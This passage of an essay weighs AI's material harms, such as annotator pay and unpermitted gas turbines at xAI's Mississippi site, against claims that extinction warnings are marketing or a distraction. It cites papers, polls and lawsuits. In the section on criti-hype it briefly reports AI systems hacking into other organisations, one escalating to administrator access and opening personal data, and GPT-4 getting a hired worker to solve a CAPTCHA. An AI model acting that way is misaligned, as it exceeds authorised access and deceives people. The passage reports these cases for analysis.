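In Kenya, OpenAI outsourced annotation to people who earned as little as $2 an hour, according to an interview with Hao reprinted by the Machine Learning Times. Filtering a model's output can also cause the post-traumatic stress that Gebru and colleagues mentioned. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers investigate their own workplaces and publish what they find. Their accounts are valuable because clients and contractors rarely describe these jobs in public. But people who volunteer to write about their work may differ from those who don't, so the accounts are better evidence of what can happen to a data worker than of what the average one earns.

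Employers can reply that $2 buys more in Nairobi than in San Francisco, and that people take these jobs because the alternatives are worse. This argument is somewhat persuasive about pay but much less so about trauma, because a lower cost of living doesn't make trauma easier to bear.

A rough calculation shows how little it would cost to pay annotators better. If 10,000 annotators (an invented number) each work 2,000 hours a year, doubling their pay from $2 to $4 an hour would cost $40 million a year, about what Anthropic pays in rent for Colossus 1 every day. Advanced AI therefore doesn't technically require low wages for annotators. Their wages stay low because contractors compete on price and can move the work to another country, which is an argument for standards that apply to the companies at the top of the chain, wherever the annotators live.

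### What a named cause makes possible

People can sue a company such as xAI, but not "AI" in general. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the American civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which requires a permit before anyone builds or runs a major source of pollution. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) describes the dispute. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that its turbines would not need permits. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. The company installed turbines between August and December.

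On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its view, but ruled that the court didn't have to agree with it and that the plant was not a mobile source. The case continues, and the NAACP wants her to order pollution controls, halt the unpermitted turbines and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

Existential-risk framing usually offers nothing as specific as this story, in which every step has a date and someone who made a decision. A regulator accepted an argument about trailers, and a company acted on it. Another official could have decided differently, and a judge now has.

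The remedies have limits, however. One violation every day for a year would cost xAI about $45 million, less than half a percent of what the data centre could earn, going by Cleanview's estimate. The penalty would matter only if the court counted many violations, so an order to install controls would probably help the neighbours more. A permit may disappoint them too, because it makes a company disclose and limit its pollution but also makes the remaining pollution legal. Mississippi's Permit Board approved the 41 permanent turbines over the objections of the NAACP and many residents.

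The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June, telling the court that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to cut off power to AI that supports military operations (Mississippi Free Press, 2026). On 19 October, Judge Brown rejected the department's attempt to end the case. The intervention is good evidence for part of Hao's argument, since officials used a claim about the importance of AI to defend a company's hold on fuel and land. But that claim was about military strength, and supporters of the Southaven power plant seem to have justified it without needing the threat of human extinction. Critics who blame the extinction narrative for the industry's demand for resources should therefore look harder at the arms race.

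Opposition has spread well beyond this lawsuit. Neighbours of the Memphis site filed a federal class action in September 2026, according to Akers's *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center*. Earthjustice reports in *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* that it has taken on more than 70 legal matters involving data centres around the United States. One legal group's caseload doesn't measure public opinion, but it does show that people are fighting over particular data centres and can do so without first settling what AI is.

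Ownership is harder to change than a permit or a wage. A city could demand a share of the revenue in return for land, or a government could run its own data centres. Either would change who profits, though a public owner could still put the turbines next to poor people, as public utilities have often done with coal plants. Criticism that concentrates on named companies, such as Musk's xAI, also risks leaving out the competition that Crawford and Hao are trying to describe. If xAI lost its turbines, its rivals would still have the same reasons to build quickly.

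### A small share of the total, and large benefits

Defenders of the industry can point out that AI uses a small part of the world's energy. According to Gaffney, data centres of all kinds, including the many unrelated to AI, use around 4 to 5% of American electricity. Chips and models are also improving, so the same answer tends to take less electricity than it did a few years ago.

Using less electricity per task doesn't necessarily reduce the total. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made it worth using steam for more things. The plans of AI companies and their suppliers suggest something similar. The Electric Power Research Institute projects that data centres' share of American electricity will reach 9 to 17% by 2030. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted proposals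 for 177 gigawatts of gas plants dedicated to data centres, about a hundred times the capacity at Southaven. Developers will drop some of these proposals, so the count measures their ambitions more than future pollution. National percentages also don't measure the air quality in Logsdon's street.

The benefits of AI in medicine and science are a stronger reply. Even Bender, who considers "AI" a marketing term, accepts that protein-folding models may have proved useful to biologists. If a model trained in Memphis helped to find one good drug, that drug could save far more people than the turbines harm. An assessment by a critic or a company will be incomplete if it leaves out either such benefits or harms such as the asthma.

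But the benefits that justify training the model don't automatically justify running turbines without pollution controls. The company could pay for the health damage, which the Southern Environmental Law Center puts at up to $44 million a year, with less than half a percent of the revenue that Cleanview's figures imply. There is a real conflict in the short term, because stopping the unpermitted turbines now might leave Colossus 2 without enough power, but it exists partly because the company didn't wait for the grid. The people who would gain from a new drug also live all over the world, while those who breathe the exhaust live in a few neighbourhoods, and a total of the benefits and harms doesn't show whether anyone has asked or compensated those residents.

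### Chips and power as points of control

People who worry about human extinction from AI also count chips and megawatts, though rarely in the journal papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed. Training a powerful model requires hardware, so anyone who wants governments to limit AI needs to know where the hardware is and how much of it is running.

The same evidence can be used to monitor AI development and to document a data centre's local effects. Epoch AI estimates a data centre's computing capacity partly by examining its cooling equipment in satellite images. Using such methods, it estimates in *AI data centers* that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has just 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Inspectors would need measurements like this if countries ever agreed to limit AI. The group's images of the Memphis project also recorded the gas turbines arriving in Mississippi month by month,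 which might be useful to a lawyer representing neighbours.

Safety advocates and materialist critics could therefore support some of the same laws, such as a duty to report large data centres or a public hearing before one gets its power. They would disagree about a well-run site. If SpaceXAI replaced the turbines with solar panels and batteries, paid its annotators well and gave Memphis a share of the profits, most of what Crawford and Hao object to at the site would be gone. The chips would be the same, though, and so would any danger from the systems trained on them. A shortage of electricity could delay a dangerous system, but AI's material harms, such as those to the site's neighbours, neither raise nor lower the chance that it will cause human extinction.

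## Who benefits from warnings of extinction

Critics who ask who profits from AI's chips and power plants often ask who profits from fear of AI too. Many of them answer that the AI companies do. Their argument from interest has four steps:

1. A company that warns that its technology could end humanity is also telling people that the technology is extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors put money into technology they believe to be that powerful.
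3. The company that gives the warning looks like a responsible guardian, and so like the right one to build the technology and advise governments about it.
4. Worried governments pass rules that cost so much to follow that only large companies can afford them, which protects those companies from new competitors.

Some critics conclude only that AI companies benefit from the warnings. Others conclude that the companies issue them in order to benefit, which is harder to show because a company can warn for honest reasons and profit by accident. Concluding from either claim that the danger is unreal would be a genetic fallacy. But people who rely on others to judge the danger still need to know how far to trust the companies.

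### Criticism that repeats the sales pitch

In 2026 the BBC published the article "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender telling the BBC that the warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

People who dislike the companies can spread the same claims. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for this in a 2021 essay. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes criti-hype as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". These critics need the hype because their story is frightening only if the product does what the seller promises. They feed it by repeating the promise to people who would never have believed the seller. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which features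 Vinsel, applies the idea to predictions that a general AI will launch nuclear missiles or turn everybody into paperclips.

Criti-hype can also lead to bad laws. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that can't do what their sellers claim, gives the example of emotion AI, software that supposedly detects what people are feeling. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act focused on the mass manipulation of emotions, which would require the software to work very well. A rule against mass manipulation doesn't protect a job applicant whom the software misjudges. Campaigners eventually got the drafters to focus on harms the software was actually causing.

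At least one AI company has made its product sound scarier than it was. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a public account of the model's training, tests and failures, described how the model got a hired worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. The article calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy" and notes that companies publish system cards voluntarily.

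The charge of criti-hype assumes that the advertised powers are exaggerated. If a product has them, a critic who mentions them is describing the product. Bender's word "unsubstantiated" was easier to defend in the spring of 2026 than it is now. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own. Anthropic has told investors that four of its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that one of them found a password, gained administrator access and opened somebody's personal information. These incidents are a long way from extinction, but they mean that a critic who talks of hype should now say which of the advertised powers is missing.

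### Whether fear brings in investment

Seymour's Jacobin article gives a simple version of the second step: if a machine could destroy everyone, it must be worth a huge share of society's resources. The technology critic Marx (2026) likewise holds in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster impress investors.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that AI funding and talk of extinction grew together. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they find no evidence that the talk caused the funding, and offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed other people at the same time. The dates support them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in the company in January 2023, two months before the pause letter and four months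 before the one-sentence statement on extinction. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the institute behind the pause letter, so readers who discount the companies' testimony should also discount his, but they can check the dates independently.

ChatGPT explains the boom, but not how investors chose between companies during it. A reputation for building something dangerous might have helped one company at another's expense. Testing this would require comparing companies that warn with similar companies that don't, or watching what investors do after a warning. Neither the critics nor Swoboda and colleagues have offered a comparison of this kind.

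Fear also seems to put some investors off. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less for that reason. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an essay from a marketing firm, cites the computer scientist Cal Newport as reporting that investors have privately asked founders to stop terrifying their customers. This is weak evidence because it is second-hand and the investors are anonymous. It is still plausible, because a product that could change everything may appeal to an early investor hoping for an enormous return but not to a purchasing manager who has to justify the contract.

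### The Anthropic share sale

Anthropic's warnings attract the most suspicion because of their timing. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent regulators draft documents for a share sale. Three days later the company said that everyone would benefit from having a way "to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the statement in an article that treats such announcements as a way to "manufacture public trust". Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions an older accusation against the company, "doom marketing", and adds that Anthropic wanted a slowdown only if its peers around the world agreed and somebody could enforce it. These conditions meant the company could suggest a slowdown without interrupting its own work, but an honest company would also ask for them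 if it believed that less careful rivals would overtake it.

Coxon resigned in September. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

Anthropic had been giving warnings for years, so almost any date for the sale would have closely followed one, even though the sequence looks suspicious. Benthall noticed the coming share sales too, and that the worry long predated them. The timing would be stronger evidence if the company had warned more often or more loudly as the sale approached, while companies with nothing to sell had not. Coxon's resignation fits the theory especially badly, since he accused the leading laboratories, including the one he had just left, of gambling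 with people's lives.

Anthropic's prospectus is poor evidence that its extinction warnings are marketing. A company selling shares to the American public has to list what could go wrong, and shareholders can sue if it leaves something out. Its lawyers therefore have reason to include human extinction whatever the founders think of it as a slogan. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, the list of risks filled 93 of 335 pages, or 28%. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages, about 15%. In Mills's chart of word counts, Anthropic leads with 69,800, against 15,600 for Meta. But length depends a good deal on the lawyers, since second place, with 50,400 words, goes to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people associate with human extinction.

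Much of Anthropic's list of risk factors presents catastrophe as a business problem. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the company for writing at length about the dangers to shareholders but little about the dangers to everyone else. This is a fair criticism of securities law, which is designed to protect investors.

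Investors bought 980 million Anthropic shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, and the price ended the first day 17% higher, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warning did not scare these investors away, but it is unclear whether it attracted them, because the prospectus also reported the company's revenue.

### The responsible guardian

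There is better evidence of cause for the third step, at least in Anthropic's case. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world enjoy AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". A company can sell protection from a danger only if someone believes the danger is real. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point", and that the company courts business customers by stressing safety. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, asks the laboratories to stop posing as "reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology" and to behave like ordinary companies, which explain what their products are good for and promise not to cause disasters.

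However, a company can present itself as a guardian without mentioning extinction much. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett compares two mostly hopeful essays from late 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Amodei, who imagines the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett finds that each man makes his company seem indispensable to the future he describes while hardly admitting that it is a business, and that their concessions about risk serve to make their optimism more credible. If he is right, promising to cure diseases can make a company look like a guardian just as warning of extinction can. Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of two texts can't show whether any reader was persuaded.

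Acting as a guardian can also harm a company. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk. Anthropic has been fighting the label in court, and Nolan reports that it expects reputational harm even if it wins. A company interested only in looking responsible could have found a less damaging way to do it, although the refusal may have pleased other customers, and the dispute is about military uses rather than extinction.

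### Rules that only large firms can meet

The fourth step is a claim about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Economists have long known that an established company can benefit from strict rules. In a hypothetical example, a law requires every AI developer to pay $5 million a year for safety audits. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audits, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half.

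In May 2023 Altman gave the critics an example to cite when he asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most capable AI systems. OpenAI would presumably have been among the first to get a licence.

The response to SB 1047, a California safety bill, casts doubt on the claim that strict safety rules benefit the biggest AI companies. The bill applied only to the largest models, so it would have burdened those companies and spared most start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it might burden the state's AI companies, and partly because it ignored smaller models that could prove just as dangerous.

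A critic can answer that the companies want weak rules that they help to write. That may well be true, and Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives push for self-regulation. But this differs from the claim in the fourth step, and telling legislators that a product may kill everyone is an odd way to get weak rules. Tobacco and energy executives, whom Swoboda and colleagues use for comparison, usually played down the dangers of their products.

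In the United States, AI companies have not yet captured regulation at the national level, because Congress has not passed the rules they were supposed to capture. Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, which suits them, but he favours this because he wants to stay ahead of China. As recently as September, he called the fear of extinction a hoax.

### How much to discount an interested witness

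Someone may still suspect that AI companies would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real. A calculation with invented figures can illustrate how much a company's warning should change that person's mind.

Suppose a person starts out 10% confident that the danger is real. In 1,000 cases that look alike to this person, the danger would be real in 100. A company that profits from warnings issues one in 80% of the cases where the danger is real and in 60% of the cases where it isn't. A scientist with nothing to gain also warns in 80% of the real cases, but in only 20% of the others, through honest error.

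| Who warns | Warnings when the danger is real | Warnings when it is not | Belief after hearing the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that gains by warning | 80 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 80 ÷ 620 ≈ 13% |
| A scientist with nothing to gain | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 80 ÷ 260 ≈ 31% |

The company's warning is only 1.33 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not (80% ÷ 60%), so it raises the listener's belief in the danger from 10% to about 13%. The scientist's warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the same listener's belief to about 31%. These results follow from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, by multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 1.33 or by 4.

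A company's interest in warning makes its warning very weak evidence of danger, but not evidence of safety. It would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. Five independent warnings of this kind would move the listener about as far as the scientist does, since 1.33 to the fifth power is about 4.2, but companies that compete for the same investors may all be copying one another.

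The result depends almost entirely on the 60% chance that a company with no real fears would still warn of extinction. That figure may be too low if warnings bring in money and have no drawbacks, but it should be much lower if they bring regulators, lawsuits and nervous customers, because such a company would then keep quiet.

### Warnings that cost the speaker

Some people have given up jobs or risked money to give a warning. Hinton left his job at Google. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI backed down after the terms became public, so he kept them. Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that a person in that position would warn in 40% of the cases where the danger was real and in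 5% of the others. The warning would then be eight times likelier when the danger was real, and would raise the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 47%. But losing money doesn't make anyone right, and people who leave a company in protest may gain fame or be acting on a grudge.

Swoboda and colleagues cite a July 2024 complaint to the financial regulator in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting the authorities to safety risks. If fear were simply good for business, OpenAI would have had little reason to keep its staff quiet. But it may have wanted to control which fears the public heard about, since a chief executive can make the company sound important by talking about superintelligence, while an employee who describes a skipped safety test makes it sound negligent.

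Even general warnings can have effects the laboratories don't want. Two days after Coxon resigned, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the laboratories as "in full panic" about public dislike of AI and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop it. Democratic senators were already attacking the industry. Ted Cruz, a Republican who is usually among the loudest supporters of beating China to advanced AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

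### The lawsuit that quotes the executives

On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. They cite cyberattacks and other incidents, along with the companies' own statements about the danger. Swenson recalls two such statements, Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's 2023 comment that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

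The groups are suing under California's law against unfair competition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they list five practices as unlawful, including using AI systems to improve AI systems and trying to build AGI or superintelligence. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computers. They also say they have suffered losses themselves, because they have had to drop other work to deal with the threat. The court has not ruled on these claims, and the groups may well lose, since a judge might think that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry.

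The lawsuit still weakens the argument from interest, because an executive who estimates the probability of extinction now gives the other side's lawyers a statement to quote. It also complicates the usual picture of who is on which side. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) comes from a consumer group that also campaigns against corporate lobbying and the energy use of big technology companies. Its lawyers took the extinction warnings at face value, rather than trying to expose them as advertising, and asked why anyone was allowed to go on building the product. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes the same argument in its title. The lawsuit might be criti-hype by Vinsel's definition, since the plaintiffs rely on the companies' claims about their own power, but it is hard to see how a court order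 to stop work would help the companies sell anything.

### Who gains if nobody worries

People outside the companies also gain from the fear. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues say that catastrophe "sells too well" and steers investors towards philosophers who study future threats. AI safety researchers also need funding. Benthall, who studies systems of many interacting agents and thinks the alarm is irrational, admits to perhaps benefiting from it.

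People can also profit from saying that the danger is imaginary. Marc Andreessen, who complains about incorrect claims of AI risk, invests in AI companies that safety laws could slow down. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he expressed scepticism about speculative predictions of what AI would be able to do. On a much smaller scale, writers who expose AI hype have books to sell. These financial interests don't make them wrong, but a reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should also discount Andreessen's reassurances. If an investor would call the danger imaginary 80% of the time when it is imaginary and 60% of the time when it is real, hearing him say so should lower a reader's estimate of the probability that it is real from 10% to only about 8%.

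## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction argument holds that talk of AI extinction draws attention or resources away from harms that AI causes now. Critics often combine it with the charge that companies profit from fear, but the argument doesn't depend on that charge, because a sincere warning from someone with nothing to sell could be just as distracting. Testing the argument requires knowing how much attention deepfakes or wrongful arrests would have received without talk of extinction, which nobody can observe directly.

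### From *Nature* to medical ethics

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* published "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared talk of doomsday to "a magician's sleight of hand", a line that the philosopher Huw Price (2024) criticises in *Big bang, low bar*. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors feared that such talk would push nations into a race, which helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening calls for regulation. The editors also objected that a few executives and technologists dominated the discussion. In May, after Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had similarly asked people to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems.

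The fullest academic version of this argument is a bioethics paper, *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024). It begins with a Buddhist tale about a hare who feels a fruit fall on its head, concludes that the earth is ending, and runs. The other animals follow, and a lion stops them just before they stampede into the sea. Jecker and colleagues think people neglect five harms while they worry about extinction: biased algorithms, false statements by chatbots, the replacement of human artists, misinformation and the loss of privacy. In one of their examples, researchers found that GPT-4 suggested different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender.

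Jecker and colleagues think people also neglect AI's possible benefits, such as new antibiotics, and other threats to humanity. They call it inconsistent to halt AI development because of existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. They assume these threats are at least as likely as AI to end humanity, which they call plausible but don't try to show. Toby Ord would reject this assumption because he considers extinction from climate change very unlikely.

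Their evidence that people are neglecting present harms is thin. They cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 55% said that AI tools could make fraud easier and 58% that the results could entrench bias. But the poll was about AI in science, so it gives little indication of how the same people would rank extinction. It also didn't measure whether anyone paid less attention to the five harms after the warnings began. Their conclusion, that people should take extinction seriously alongside everything else, is milder than their opening story.

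*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema, describes how talk of extinction could distract from present harms. People and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so prominent subjects tend to become more prominent. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which subjects lose attention. A newspaper that runs a long article on extinction might drop one about biased hiring software, or one about football. The extinction article might also lead readers to take an interest in AI and then in hiring software.

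### The argument taken apart

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews so that they could test it:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation; it lets companies frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
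2. If it has those effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes now.
3. Therefore it distracts people from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether they are true. For each effect, the paper examines whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

They doubt that the talk caused the investment boom, and they point out that investors' money could also pay for work on current problems. Executives already had a lot of influence over policy, and many signatories of the statement on extinction were academics or politicians with nothing to sell. Companies and politicians also respond to present problems. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google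 took the feature offline. California's governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

The authors object to the second premise, arguing that attention to one subject does not always take attention away from another. Someone who worries about extinction may come to support regulating AI in general. The authors concede, though, that there could be "some" distraction. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which a regulator worried about extinction might consider useless. The two would therefore spend the same budget differently.

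These replies vary in strength. The Google episode shows that a company will act quickly on a present harm that embarrasses it in front of customers, but annotators' low pay rarely does that. The record on legislation is better evidence, because anyone can look up which bills a governor signed. Such checks matter because Risto Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, is one of the groups that critics accuse of causing the distraction. The paper's conclusion that the critics' claims are "largely unsupported" means only that the critics haven't proved their case, and better evidence might still prove it.

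The question is hard to settle partly because "distraction" can refer to a reader's worries, a newspaper's coverage, a foundation's grants or a parliament's time, and any of these can change while the others stay the same.

### What individuals worry about

The best evidence concerns individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing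 consistent across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read about catastrophe with the control group. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

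| What participants rated | Experiment | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
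| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The catastrophe headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings for immediate harms rose slightly or hardly moved, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

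One result does support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing that many at a 5% threshold without a correction would produce three or four false positives (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The drop also did not reappear in the larger third experiment. It was probably a fluke, although the third experiment had no British participants, so an effect in Britain remains possible.

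A more basic limit of the design is that people can rate both kinds of harm eight out of ten, but they have limited attention to divide between them. Participants also saw five headlines once, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. Hoes said in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more cautious claim than the paper's title.

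In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a message test from October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked only fourth.

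Asking people to rate each concern would not have shown this difference. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. The levels of concern were similar, but people seldom chose extinction when they had to choose between the risks.

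The test measured what might get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, so it can't show whether hearing about extinction makes them care less about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues, who ran the test, consider extinction a real danger, and they advise others who share that fear to talk about jobs and children. If campaigners follow this advice, fear of extinction will bring more publicity to present harms. Critics might still object that the campaigners care about those harms only as a means of getting the laws they want, and could drop them afterward.

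Public concern about extinction has since become widespread. In September 2026, the month Coxon resigned, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll in the United States were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The two polls used different questions, so they don't show whether one worry displaced the other. A pollster would have to ask the same people to rank the same harms year after year to find out.

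### What newspapers cover

Counts of news articles suggest that extinction has not taken over coverage of AI. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 31,252 articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the pause letter and the statement on extinction. They used a language model to find the harms in each article and sort them by a standard list of AI risks, which has a category for loss of control and dangerous capabilities. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common, both overall and in left-leaning American outlets, while right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use.

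The sample is skewed because the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified. Many of the rest were behind paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers, including some that officials read, may be underrepresented.

These totals don't show what happened when the warnings began. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish newspapers, comes closer. It reports that the number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Articles about short-term risks increased most and those about long-term risks more modestly, while most articles made no argument about risk. Because coverage of both kinds of risk grew together, the study counts against a strong version of the distraction argument, although short-term risks might have gained even more coverage if nobody had been writing about extinction.

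*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), another comparison of news before and after ChatGPT, found that coverage had become more alarmed but also vaguer. The share of articles that used the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and references to "AI risks" that didn't specify the risk became more common. Such vague warnings are not much help, because a reader who learns only that AI is dangerous has no more reason to ask about a biased hiring tool than about a runaway machine.

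The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of harmful events involving AI that the media have reported. Coverage of these events has grown, but it makes up a smaller share of all AI news than before. To take invented figures, if stories about harm doubled from 100 to 200 while all AI stories grew from 1,000 to 4,000, the share would fall from 10% to 5%. That fall would not prove that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because the other 3,800 stories might mostly be about stock prices and new products.

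Present harms also compete with one another for attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to others. *Brainrot* (2026) says that companies and technical researchers have neglected the damage AI may do to people's thinking and mental health. Allaham and colleagues likewise found little news coverage of harms that arise from the way people interact with AI. People who talk about extinction aren't obviously to blame for this neglect, since Jecker and colleagues also leave dependence on chatbots off their list of five present harms.

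### Where the money goes

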